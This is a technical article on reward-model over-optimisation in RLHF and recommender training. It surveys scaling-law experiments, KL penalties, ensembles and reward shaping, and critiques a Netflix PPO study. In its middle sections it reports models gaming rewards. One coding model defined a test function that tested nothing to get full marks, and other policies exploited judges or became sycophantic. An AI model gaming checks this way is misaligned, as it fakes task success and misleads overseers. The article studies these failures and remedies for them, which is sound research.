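| True rating | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Proxy score | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 5 |

The formula gives the best policy for each β (the KL divergences are in nats, the unit that natural logarithms produce):

| | Probability of film D | KL from initial policy | Mean proxy score | Mean true rating |
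| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial policy | 1% | 0 | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| β = 1 | 3.5% | 0.08 | 3.83 | 3.69 |
| β = 0.5 | 10.4% | 0.32 | 3.99 | 3.57 |
| β = 0.25 | 50.1% | 1.83 | 4.48 | 2.48 |

At β = 1, training works as intended. The policy moves from film C to film A, film D stays rare, and the mean true rating is close to the highest this reward model allows. At β = 0.5, the mean true rating is already lower than before training, and at β = 0.25, half of all recommendations are for a one-star film. The proxy score rises throughout. If the reward model had scored film D correctly, the mean true rating at β = 0.25 would have been 3.96.

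The reward model is correct on 99% of the initial policy's recommendations, so it would have looked nearly perfect in a test on them.

### Why the highest predictions are too high

Small random errors in the reward model are enough for optimisation to go wrong. Suppose every film in a catalogue deserves 3.5 stars, and the predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. For a film chosen at random, the prediction is right on average. But the highest prediction among 10 films averages 3.96, the highest among 1,000 averages 4.47, and the highest among a million averages 4.96. Picking the film with the highest prediction mostly means picking the one with the largest positive error. This selection effect grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates.

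If the films differ in quality, part of the apparent gain is real. When true quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the expected quality of a film with a given proxy score is

mean + (proxy score − mean) × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

Half the apparent gain is real when the reward's error has the same variance as true quality, but only a fifth is real when the error variance is four times as large, which is a fair description of a weak reward.

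Under these assumptions, though, a higher proxy score always means somewhat higher expected quality. Quality can fall only if the errors depend on the item. In a recommender they probably do, because the reward model is much less accurate for films with few ratings. Suppose its errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for 100 popular films and 0.5 for 10,000 obscure ones. The largest error in a film's favour is then about 0.25 points among the popular films and about 1.9 among the obscure ones, so obscure films fill the top of the list even if they are worse on average.

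### Human ratings of over-optimised summaries

Stiennon and colleagues tested how people judge heavily optimised summaries. They trained several policies using PPO with different β values, one of which ended up 250 nats from the supervised model. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Lightly optimised policies improved on the supervised model, but with more optimisation, the labellers' preference fell further and further below what the reward model predicted. Eventually the reward model became anti-correlated with their preferences.

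That test used an early version of the reward model, but later versions had flaws of the same kind. When labellers improved a summary in a way that made it shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. Such a bias towards longer summaries does little harm when the model scores ordinary summaries, but a policy that optimises the score can exploit it on every summary.

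A better reward model delays the decline. Stiennon and colleagues also optimised summaries for ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the learned reward models.

In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. A model that overfits does worse on held-out examples of the same task, so ordinary validation detects it. An over-optimised policy gets higher proxy scores even on prompts it never trained on, so detecting the problem requires a different measure of quality.

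### The gold-reward experiment

Human comparisons cost too much to trace the whole curve, so Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), replaced human judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as better. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels and optimised policies against the proxies alone. They could then measure the gold score of any policy at any point in training.

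They optimised using PPO and best-of-n. All but one set of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. Best-of-n involves no training. It samples n responses from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the initial policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) notes that for bounded rewards, under some technical conditions, best-of-n comes close to the optimum derived above.

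In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold score over the initial policy, Gao and colleagues fitted

- best-of-n: R = d (a − b d)
- PPO: R = d (a − b log d)

Here a describes the early gain and b how quickly it erodes, and each method has its own values. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β is unrelated to the KL penalty.) Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = a / 2b and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under the second, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at 2.7 times that distance.

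Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The PPO formula has weaker support. They chose it after trying several others, and it can't hold near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model, but that a quadratic in d fits about equally well, so the rise and fall in true quality is better established than the exact curve.

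PPO moved much farther from the initial policy than best-of-n for the same change in score. The two methods looked similar when their gold scores were plotted against the proxy score instead of the KL divergence, and PPO reached a somewhat higher gold peak. A KL divergence that is safe for one algorithm is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for another.

Gao and colleagues relate the two parts of the formula to two versions of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They interpret *a* as reflecting the selection effect, which makes the gain smaller than the proxy score suggests. They attribute *b* mostly to the policy leaving the range of the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where extra length improves the answer.

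### Larger reward models and more data

Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores and a slower decline. For PPO, the coefficient a was about the same for every proxy size, and only b shrank as the proxies grew. A larger policy didn't over-optimise more. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started with a higher gold score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

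More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance, and optimising against them achieved little. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times made no difference. Recommenders therefore can't make up for missing feedback by training longer on the feedback they have.

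Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy should move for a given amount of data. In their model, responses have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. They prove that a policy within K nats of the initial one, using M comparisons, can't gain more than

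σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data. A smaller K wastes information, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. The ceiling also rises very slowly. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises it by 37%.

To test this, they used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The best gold score followed the square root of log M with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99 in every setting, though a plain logarithm fitted equally well for the smallest proxies. They used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses by exp(r/β), which approximates the optimum directly, rather than PPO. Nobody has yet confirmed the law for policies trained with PPO.

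Developers can also collect new labels during training. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model k times, at equal distances along the way, raises the final gold score by b d log k. They assume, without testing it, that a and b stay the same in each round.

### What the KL penalty changed

In one set of runs, Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty of varying strength. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, so it affected the gold score like stopping early. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

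The four-film example fits this finding. Each β picks a point on a single path, and the path leads to film D.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result with newer models. The experiment used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B against a 14-billion-parameter judge, with KL penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. A stronger judge's scores indicated that the policies exploited their training judge to a similar degree at every weight. A stronger KL penalty also failed to help a recommender described in a later section.

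A strong enough penalty can stop the exploitation, but may stop the learning too. In October 2026, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on programming problems. The grader had a loophole: the model could define its own test function, and a function that tested nothing earned full marks. Results under the system prompt used in training were:

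| | Correct solutions | Exploited the loophole |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 38.0% | 0% |
| GRPO | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| GRPO with ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0% |
| GRPO with KL penalty under the default prompt only | 44.2% | 0.2% |

The ordinary penalty eliminated the cheating, but Zhao and colleagues conclude that it did so largely by preventing useful change. Across four system prompts, accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's. Their alternative trains the model with a system prompt but applies the penalty to its behaviour without one, and this kept most of the gain. Accuracy varied by several points between runs, so the difference in cheating is much clearer than the difference in accuracy. The fault was also in a program, not a learned reward model, and it isn't obvious what in a recommender would correspond to the default prompt.

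*Wrong the Same Way* (2026), which also studies rewards from automatic checkers, reports a case where a stronger penalty reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The paper attributes this to the penalty keeping the model close to the initial policy's mix of good and bad ways to earn the reward, which helps only if that mix is better than the one training would otherwise have produced.

### What a gold model leaves out

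The gold model is only a model of people's preferences. It has the same architecture as the proxies, so it may make some of the same errors, and Gao and colleagues list such correlations as a reason the results may not carry over to human judges. Their proxies also had advantages that a recommender's reward model lacks. The labels contained no noise, and the labelled responses came from a language model policy, whereas a recommender's data comes from an older system that showed people only a small selection of items. Over-optimisation may well start earlier in recommendation as a result.

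The experiment also does not distinguish between what people choose and what is good for them. Lambert describes how, in April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that agreed with almost anything users said, and withdrew it three days later. OpenAI had added a reward model trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this signal outweighed the others during reinforcement learning. The update did well in offline tests, and users in the A/B test preferred it. A live test can miss over-optimisation if it measures the same reactions that the reward model learned from.

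### When errors have heavy tails

The KL penalty has limited the damage in the results so far, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that it may not do so if the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the probability that a response from the initial policy scores above t is 1/t³, and that the highest scores are pure error. One response in a million then scores above 100. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time raises the mean score by about 1.5, at a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. Responses scoring above 10,000 are far rarer, but producing them only 0.01% of the time gives the same gain, and the divergence drops to 0.002 nats. With still higher-scoring responses, the policy can reach any mean score at a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Nearly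 all its responses are the same as before, so true quality hardly changes. If the probability of a score above t were exp(−t), the same gain would require a divergence of about one nat, however high the scores of the added responses.

These policies exist, but the proof doesn't show that PPO would find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of thousands of sampled responses looked mostly light-tailed. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found only modest scores. Producing the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have raised the mean score by less than 0.03 points, with a KL divergence of 13 nats.

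Kwa and colleagues show that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes true quality grow without bound. Since Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, Kwa and colleagues suspect that real errors aren't independent of quality. Optimisation can fail even when errors average zero at every level of quality. For example, if a reward model is exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for mediocre ones, the highest scores can all belong to mediocre outputs.

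Predicted star ratings and click probabilities have an upper limit, so they can't have heavy tails in this sense. Watch time is less clear. However, an upper limit doesn't prevent ordinary over-optimisation, which occurs in the four-film example even though no score is above 5.

A chi-squared penalty may offer more protection than a KL penalty. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), a paper on robot control, cites a proof that the chi-squared divergence provides guarantees that KL can't. This divergence is Σ π(a)²/π₀(a) − 1, so it grows with the probability ratio rather than its logarithm. For the item in the previous section whose probability rose from one in ten million to 1, the KL divergence is about 16 and the chi-squared divergence is about ten million. A penalty that large would keep a recommender away from obscure items it overrates, but also from some that people would love.

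### Several reward models instead of one

If errors are partly random, several reward models should disagree about the items that one of them overrates. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the gold-reward experiment with ensembles of five reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, and in some runs a quarter of the labels were wrong. They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

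For best-of-n, all three raised the final gold score, by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty also showed no over-optimisation. For PPO, they reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 removed the rest without noticeably reducing performance, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance significantly.

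*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows that a natural Bayesian way of averaging over an uncertain reward, which averages exp(r/β) instead of r, makes things worse. When the uncertainty is normally distributed, this adds variance/(2β) to the mean reward, so the policy gets a bonus for outputs whose reward is more uncertain.

Ensembles can't correct errors that all their members share. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles reduced over-optimisation but left several kinds of exploitation in place, because all the reward models made similar mistakes. Members that differed in their pretraining did better than members that differed only in the final stage of training. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this limit mathematically. As an ensemble grows, the policy trained against it approaches the one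 that maximises the members' average reward, including any bias they share. This is a serious limit for recommenders. In the earlier example of horror films shown only to horror fans, five reward models trained on the same log may all make the same mistake, and their agreement would make the predicted reward look more reliable than it is.

### Bounded rewards

Another approach leaves the reward model alone and limits how much a high score is worth. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the score r with

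σ(r − r_ref)

where σ is the logistic function and r_ref is the score of a response from the initial policy, or an average over several such comparisons. The result lies between 0 and 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it is the predicted probability that a person would prefer the new response. The reward rises fastest where training starts and flattens out at high scores, which they found to be the least reliable.

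They trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO and had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compare its responses with those of the supervised model. These are the length-adjusted win rates on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark:

| | After one pass over the data | At the best checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO with the raw score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Mean of five reward models' weights | 60.7% | 70.0% |
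| Scores rescaled to the range seen so far | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Logistic reward | 70.8% | 69.4% |

PPO on the raw score ruined the model by the end of training, but at its best the model was as good as any of the others. The logistic reward makes the good period last longer, giving developers more time to stop, but doesn't improve the best model. It was also the only one of the three remedies in the table that held up over a second pass. Fu and colleagues still expect reward exploitation to appear if training goes on long enough.

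This follows from the formula for the optimum. The logistic function preserves the order of scores, so film D still has the highest score. With film A's score as the reference, the best policy at β = 0.25 now has a mean true rating of 3.69 instead of 2.48, but at β = 0.05 the mean falls to 2.02.

Fu and colleagues saw no reward hacking when they used GRPO, and suggest this is because GRPO has no value model. But the next experiment shows that GRPO isn't safe in general.

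### Penalties that change during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, October 2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model on counselling and creative writing with a variant of GRPO. When the reward model was the only source of reward, the scores it gave kept rising while results on outside benchmarks peaked and then declined. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

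Their remedy is to look for such habits during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and may add one penalty to a list, describing a habit that the reward model seems to encourage. A smaller model checks every response against the current list, and each match lowers the response's score by half a point. The software drops a penalty once none of the sampled responses triggers it.

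| | Counselling: best | Counselling: final | Writing: best | Writing: final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Unlike the logistic reward, this raised the peak score as well as the final one, though scores still fell slightly after the peak. Retraining the reward model on the behaviours already found didn't prevent new exploitation.

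The method depends on a flaw being visible in the outputs. A language model can detect that every story is about a galaxy, and it could probably detect that a recommender offers everyone the same few films. But it can't detect from a list of recommendations that a user would dislike a film that no similar user has rated.

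## The Netflix study: PPO on film and book recommendations

In March 2026, Chidambaram and colleagues reported a test on recommenders comparable to the language-model experiments in the previous section, using three public datasets and one from Netflix. They trained each recommender with PPO against a learned reward model. On the public datasets, PPO made the recommenders much worse at finding items that users went on to choose and rate highly. They attribute this to reward hacking and propose a supervised method that doesn't use a reward model. Their results fit this explanation well in some runs and poorly in others.

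### Data, recommender and test

Two of the public datasets come from MovieLens, a website where people rate films. The third contains book ratings from Amazon reviews. For the Netflix data, the paper gives only orders of magnitude.

| | Users | Items | Interactions per user | Test cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MovieLens 1M | 6,040 | 3,706 | 166 | 1,530 |
| MovieLens 20M | 138,493 | 26,744 | 144 | 40,667 |
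| Amazon Books | 811,227 | 695,762 | 14 | 424,271 |
| Netflix | millions | thousands | tens | thousands |

The average user has rated 4.5% of the films in MovieLens 1M, 0.5% of those in MovieLens 20M and 0.002% of the books.

The recommender is HSTU, a transformer-like architecture that Meta introduced in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024). Chidambaram and colleagues first trained it by behaviour cloning on each dataset. The cloned model was both their baseline and the starting point for every other method. The reward model is the network's small reward head, which they trained alongside the recommender.

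The tests on the public datasets count only hidden items that the user rated 4.5 stars or higher. On MovieLens 1M and Amazon Books, which use whole stars, only five-star items count.

The Netflix test was probably somewhat different. In October 2025, Chidambaram, Xu and colleagues described an earlier stage of the work in *Post-Training Generative Recommenders with Advantage-Weighted Supervised Finetuning*, a post on Netflix's technology blog. They scored rewards from 1 to 5, tested on later data than they trained on, and kept only "high-reward" histories, those with a total reward above the median. The 2026 paper also labels its Netflix results as coming from high-reward histories.

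### The reward model against simple averages

Chidambaram and colleagues compared the reward model's errors with those of three predictions that need no machine learning: the user's average rating, the item's average rating, and the average of all ratings.

| | Error | User's average | Item's average | Overall average | Reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MovieLens 1M | squared | 1.078 | **0.918** | 1.239 | 1.217 |
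| | absolute | 0.823 | **0.762** | 0.927 | 0.868 |
| MovieLens 20M | squared | 0.955 | **0.890** | 1.094 | 0.896 |
| | absolute | 0.759 | 0.732 | 0.842 | **0.731** |
| Amazon Books | squared | 1.158 | **0.729** | 1.187 | 1.107 |
| | absolute | 0.741 | **0.565** | 0.864 | 0.814 |
| Netflix | squared | **2.412** | 2.568 | 2.568 | 2.486 |
| | absolute | 2.112 | 2.442 | 2.451 | **1.916** |

On the public datasets, the reward model was more accurate than the item's average rating in one comparison out of six, by about a thousandth of a star. On MovieLens 1M, its squared error was only 2% lower than the error from giving every film the overall average rating. Using each film's own average lowered the error by 26%.

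Chidambaram and colleagues find this unsurprising because a user's history covers so little of the catalogue. That makes it hard to predict how a particular person will differ from other users, but it doesn't explain why the reward model did worse than the average across users, which it could have learned from the same log. A better reward model was therefore possible, at least on MovieLens 1M and Amazon Books, and part of the weakness probably comes from how they built or trained theirs.

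In the Netflix rows, the reward model had the lowest absolute error, although the paper's text refers to squared error. The figures also can't be correct as labelled, because a mean absolute error can't exceed the square root of the mean squared error. For the reward model that limit is 1.58, but the table gives a mean absolute error of 1.916. Perhaps the two rows use different scales.

### DPO with a reward model as judge

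The study also tested Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of outputs. DPO starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Rearranging that formula expresses an item's reward through the policy's own probabilities, as β log [π(a) / π₀(a)] plus a term that is the same for every item. In the Bradley-Terry model only differences between rewards matter, so the extra term cancels. For a pair in which a person preferred a to b, this gives the loss that *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) sets out:

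loss = −log σ( β log [π(a) / π₀(a)] − β log [π(b) / π₀(b)] )

Training increases the probability of a relative to b from what it was under the initial policy. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the initial one. Ordinary DPO needs no separate reward model because people supply the preferences.

Recommendation logs contain no such preferences. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore had the policy propose two items and used the reward model's scores to choose the preferred one, which exposed DPO to the same reward model errors as PPO. DPO's loss also doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are, so two films scored 4.11 and 4.10 produce the same loss as two scored 5 and 1. With a weak reward model, many of these preferences may be close to random.

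### Results

On MovieLens 1M, PPO raised the mean proxy score from 3.87 to 4.48, while NDCG@10 fell from 0.1304 to 0.0303. The hit rate in the top ten fell from 24.1% to 6.7%, or from about 368 of the 1,530 test cases to about 103. On Amazon Books, the proxy score rose from 4.28 to 4.45 and NDCG@10 fell from 0.0328 to 0.0094. On MovieLens 20M, the proxy score rose only from 3.74 to 3.75, and NDCG@10 fell from 0.1753 to 0.1164.

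The table shows the change in NDCG@10, then the change in the proxy score. The last two methods are supervised. They train on logged choices and give more weight to those with higher rewards.

| | MovieLens 1M | MovieLens 20M | Amazon Books | Netflix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | −76.8% / +15.8% | −33.6% / +0.4% | −71.3% / +4.0% | −4.9% / +13.4% |
| DPO | −93.0% / −12.8% | −88.8% / +17.7% | −97.6% / +13.5% | −99.3% / +19.2% |
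| Reward-weighted | +10.2% / −5.5% | +5.4% / +1.4% | +6.4% / +1.2% | baseline |
| Exponentially weighted | +12.3% / −4.5% | +9.1% / +3.3% | +8.5% / +1.3% | +106.2% / +17.3% |

The baseline for the public datasets is behaviour cloning, but for Netflix it is reward-weighted training, which is harder to beat. On the public datasets, reward weighting improved NDCG@10 by 5% to 10% over behaviour cloning. If it improved NDCG@10 by as much on the Netflix data, PPO's score there was about level with behaviour cloning's or slightly above it. Catastrophic collapse is too strong a description of PPO's result on the Netflix data, although Chidambaram and colleagues apply it to all datasets.

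On the Netflix data, PPO lowered the hit rate by 15% in the top 10 and by 36% in the top 50. On the public datasets, the drop was larger near the top of the list. On MovieLens 1M, for example, the hit rate fell by 72% in the top 10 and by 57% in the top 50. PPO may have failed in different ways on different datasets.

### How well reward hacking fits the figures

To check for reward hacking, Chidambaram and colleagues used each trained recommender to generate 10 items for each of 10,000 histories, then averaged the reward model's scores. In their tables, PPO and DPO achieved the highest scores only on Amazon Books, although the researchers write that they did so on all four datasets.

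PPO on MovieLens 1M is the clearest case of reward hacking. It had by far the highest proxy score of any method, but its NDCG@10 fell by three quarters. DPO shows the same pattern on MovieLens 20M, Amazon Books and the Netflix data.

On MovieLens 1M, however, DPO finished with the lowest proxy score of all, 13% below where it started, even though the reward model had labelled every comparison DPO trained on. A policy that had learned to exploit the reward model would have scored higher, so this looks more like a failure to optimise the reward at all.

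The PPO result on MovieLens 20M also doesn't fit the explanation that PPO recommends overrated items. PPO raised the proxy score by 0.016 points, less than either supervised method did, yet NDCG@10 fell by a third. Overrated items can't fully explain that drop if the policy hardly moved towards higher-scoring items overall. On the Netflix data, exponential weighting raised the proxy score more than PPO did and doubled NDCG@10, so a large rise in the proxy score isn't by itself evidence of reward hacking.

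The results across datasets give the explanation some support, though the paper doesn't mention this. PPO did the most damage where the reward model was weakest. On MovieLens 1M and Amazon Books, the reward model's squared error was 33% and 52% higher than the error from predicting the item's average, and PPO lost 77% and 71% of its NDCG@10. On MovieLens 20M the two errors were almost equal and the loss was 34%. On the Netflix data the reward model was slightly better and the loss was 5%. However, there are only four datasets, and the Netflix one has a different baseline and doubtful error figures. DPO also doesn't fit the pattern, since it lost about 90% or more on every dataset.

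The study does not report which items PPO learned to recommend. A list of them would be the most direct evidence on whether reward hacking caused the collapse, because if it did, the reward model should overrate those items in particular.

### Poor tuning

PPO's results depend heavily on its settings, and the paper reports few of them. Chidambaram and colleagues describe the algorithm as standard PPO, with clipped ratios and advantages computed from the reward model. Their account of the experiments and their appendices don't give a KL coefficient or confirm that they used a KL penalty. They also omit the clipping range, the learning rate, the number of samples per history, and whether PPO had a separate value model. The appendices contain proofs, the distribution of ratings, and plots of the metrics during training.

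The KL coefficient matters most, since one copied from a language model paper would hardly restrain a recommender. Because the coefficient is unknown, the experiment can't show whether a stronger penalty would have prevented the collapse.

Training time matters too. Chidambaram and colleagues trained for 30 epochs on MovieLens 1M, 12 on MovieLens 20M and 10 on Amazon Books. They write that PPO and DPO collapsed fairly early, but they mention no initial improvement. Over-optimisation would normally produce one. Fu and colleagues' language model, for example, improved under PPO before it collapsed.

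The researchers tried a range of values for their own method's one setting on each public dataset, but they report no such search for PPO. A fair comparison would have tuned PPO's KL coefficient in the same way.

### Forgetting what users choose next

PPO may also have weakened the recommender's learned ability to predict users' next choices, which is what the test measures. PPO's reward depends only on how highly a user would rate an item, not on whether the user would choose it. The two supervised methods train on logged choices throughout, so they keep reinforcing that ability. The Netflix study doesn't report mixing ordinary next-item training into PPO, though a similar remedy mostly worked for InstructGPT.

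Reinforcement learning can do such damage without a learned reward model, as it did in the GRPO experiment by Chen and colleagues. To find out why the hit rate fell deep in the list, they repeated the training with only part of the update. When they kept only the positive advantages, the drop disappeared, but so did the gain at the top of the list. When they kept only the negative advantages, the hit rate in the top 500 fell by 19 to 21 points. Lowering the probability of plausible items for one user also lowers it for similar users, some of whom would have chosen those items.

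DPO also did harm in their experiments. When the losing item in each pair came from the recommender's top candidates, the hit rate in the top 500 fell by 4.1 points for office products, with no gain at the top of the list. When the losing item was random, the top-500 hit rate hardly changed. In the Netflix study's version of DPO, both items come from the policy, so the losing item is usually one the recommender scored fairly high.

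These losses are much smaller than the collapse on MovieLens 1M, so they probably account for only part of it. But they suggest that avoiding the reward model may not be the supervised methods' only advantage. Those methods also give every logged choice a positive weight and never single out an item to make less likely. GPTRec, a recommender covered in the next section, is a partial control because it was trained with PPO on a computed metric.

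The blog post by Chidambaram and colleagues gives further evidence that some uses of the reward model weren't harmful. Their method at that time, advantage-weighted supervised fine-tuning, also trained on logged choices, but weighted them partly by the reward model's estimates. They found these estimates very uncertain for any single event, yet still useful for telling high-reward events from low-reward ones. The method beat reward-weighted behaviour cloning, PPO and DPO. A weak reward model may therefore be useful for ranking choices that users have already made, even if its estimates are poor for items they have never seen.

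### A metric that favours logged items

A third possibility is that PPO's recommendations were better than the metrics suggest, because NDCG@10 counts only the hidden film as correct, even if the others recommended were good. MovieLens also orders films by when the user rated them, which may not be the order in which they watched them.

This probably doesn't explain all of the drop in PPO's top-50 hit rate on MovieLens 1M, from 50% to 21%. The test keeps only items the user rated very highly, so a recommender that had become better at finding films users love should still find many of them. The reward model was also too inaccurate on that dataset to guide the policy reliably to better films.

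The MovieLens data would allow a more direct check. Users in the smaller dataset rated 166 films on average, so some of PPO's recommendations must be films that the same user rated at another time. Comparing those ratings with the ratings of films that the original recommender suggests would give a rough measure of quality that doesn't depend on the next item, though it would cover only films that users had decided to watch. The study doesn't report this comparison or a live test.

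### Supervised training weighted by observed rewards

The method that Chidambaram and colleagues recommend, exponential reward-weighted supervised fine-tuning, changes behaviour cloning very little. It continues training the recommender on logged choices, but multiplies the loss for each choice by a weight that depends on the reward the user actually gave:

loss = −average of exp(r / λ) log π(a | x)

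Here x is the user's history, a the item they chose, r the observed reward, and λ a "temperature" that sets how strongly rewards count. With λ = 1, a five-star choice has 7.4 times the weight of a three-star choice. With λ = 0.5 it has 55 times the weight, and with λ = 2 only 2.7 times. With plain reward weighting, which uses r itself as the weight, it has 1.7 times the weight.

With enough data and a flexible enough model, this training leads to the policy

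π_λ(a) = π_log(a) exp(r(a) / λ) / Z

where π_log(a) is the probability of item a in the log and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. It has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, but with observed rewards in place of the reward model's predictions. In the earlier example of three films with ratings of 3, 4 and 5 and probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the expected rating rises from 3.7 to 4.03 at λ = 2, 4.35 at λ = 1 and 4.76 at λ = 0.5.

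The method doesn't need samples from the policy, a value model, or the probability that the old system would show each item. But it loses the main attraction of PPO, which is the ability to try items that aren't in the log. An item that nobody has chosen gets no weight, so it can benefit only if the network generalises to it from similar items or users.

### What the noise bound guarantees

Observed rewards contain noise, because the same person might give a film four stars one day and five the next. Chidambaram and colleagues prove a limit on how much harm the noise can do. They assume that the errors are independent, average zero, and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For any given history, with probability at least 1 − δ,

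V(π_λ) ≥ V(π_log) − 2σ √(2 ln(2N / δ))

V is a policy's expected true reward and N is the number of items. The proof has three steps:

1. Giving more weight to items with high observed rewards can't lower the expected *observed* reward.
2. With probability at least 1 − δ, none of the N observed rewards is off by more than ε = σ √(2 ln(2N / δ)).
3. When that holds, each policy's expected true reward is within ε of its expected observed reward, so the new policy can be at most 2ε worse than the old one.

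The bound grows very slowly with catalogue size. With δ = 0.05, it is 9.8σ for the 3,706 films of MovieLens 1M and 11.7σ for the 695,762 books, a catalogue 188 times larger. But ratings from 1 to 5 can't differ by more than 4 points, so on MovieLens 1M the bound is informative only if σ is below about 0.41.

A second bound includes the temperature. If true rewards lie between 0 and R, then

V(π_λ) ≥ V(π_log) − R (e^(2ε/λ) − 1)

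Raising λ reduces the possible loss and the influence of noise, but a high λ also keeps the policy close to the log and so prevents improvement. This bound is also loose. On MovieLens 1M, with σ = 0.5 and R = 5, guaranteeing a loss of at most half a star would take a λ of about 51. Chidambaram and colleagues advise choosing λ by validation instead.

Their experiments show the trade-off at much lower temperatures. On all three public datasets, every metric rose and then fell as λ increased, peaking at roughly 0.5 to 1.0. The pattern was the same whether they used the best epoch or the last one, so stopping training earlier wouldn't have removed the decline at low λ.

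The proofs of both bounds assume an observed reward for every item and a model that reaches π_λ exactly. These assumptions matter a great deal in practice, because a real log records one choice for a given history and the network has to estimate the rewards for the other items from similar histories.

The exponential form also improved NDCG@10 only modestly on the public datasets, by 2% to 4% over plain reward weighting. On MovieLens 1M it placed 16 more of the 1,530 held-out films in the top ten, which could be chance. On the Netflix data it doubled NDCG@10, and the paper gives no specific reason for such a large difference.

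### Is the method immune to reward hacking?

Chidambaram and colleagues call the method "immune to reward hacking" because it never queries a learned reward model. This is correct in the narrow sense that, without a reward model, a policy cannot learn to recommend items that such a model overrates.

The broader claim is doubtful, because observed rewards are also proxies. The Netflix researchers note in their blog post that a viewer may stop watching a favourite show for lack of time, or finish a long one without really enjoying it. If watch time is the reward, exponential weighting favours whatever people watch for longest. The noise bound does not protect against this, because it assumes that errors average zero, and errors that always favour long shows do not average zero.

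Random errors can also mislead the method. Two people might choose an obscure film and both happen to rate it generously. At a low λ, those two records carry great weight, and the log has no other data to correct them. The decline at low temperatures is what one would expect from this kind of mistake, because the policy fits the recorded reward more closely while the recommendations get worse.

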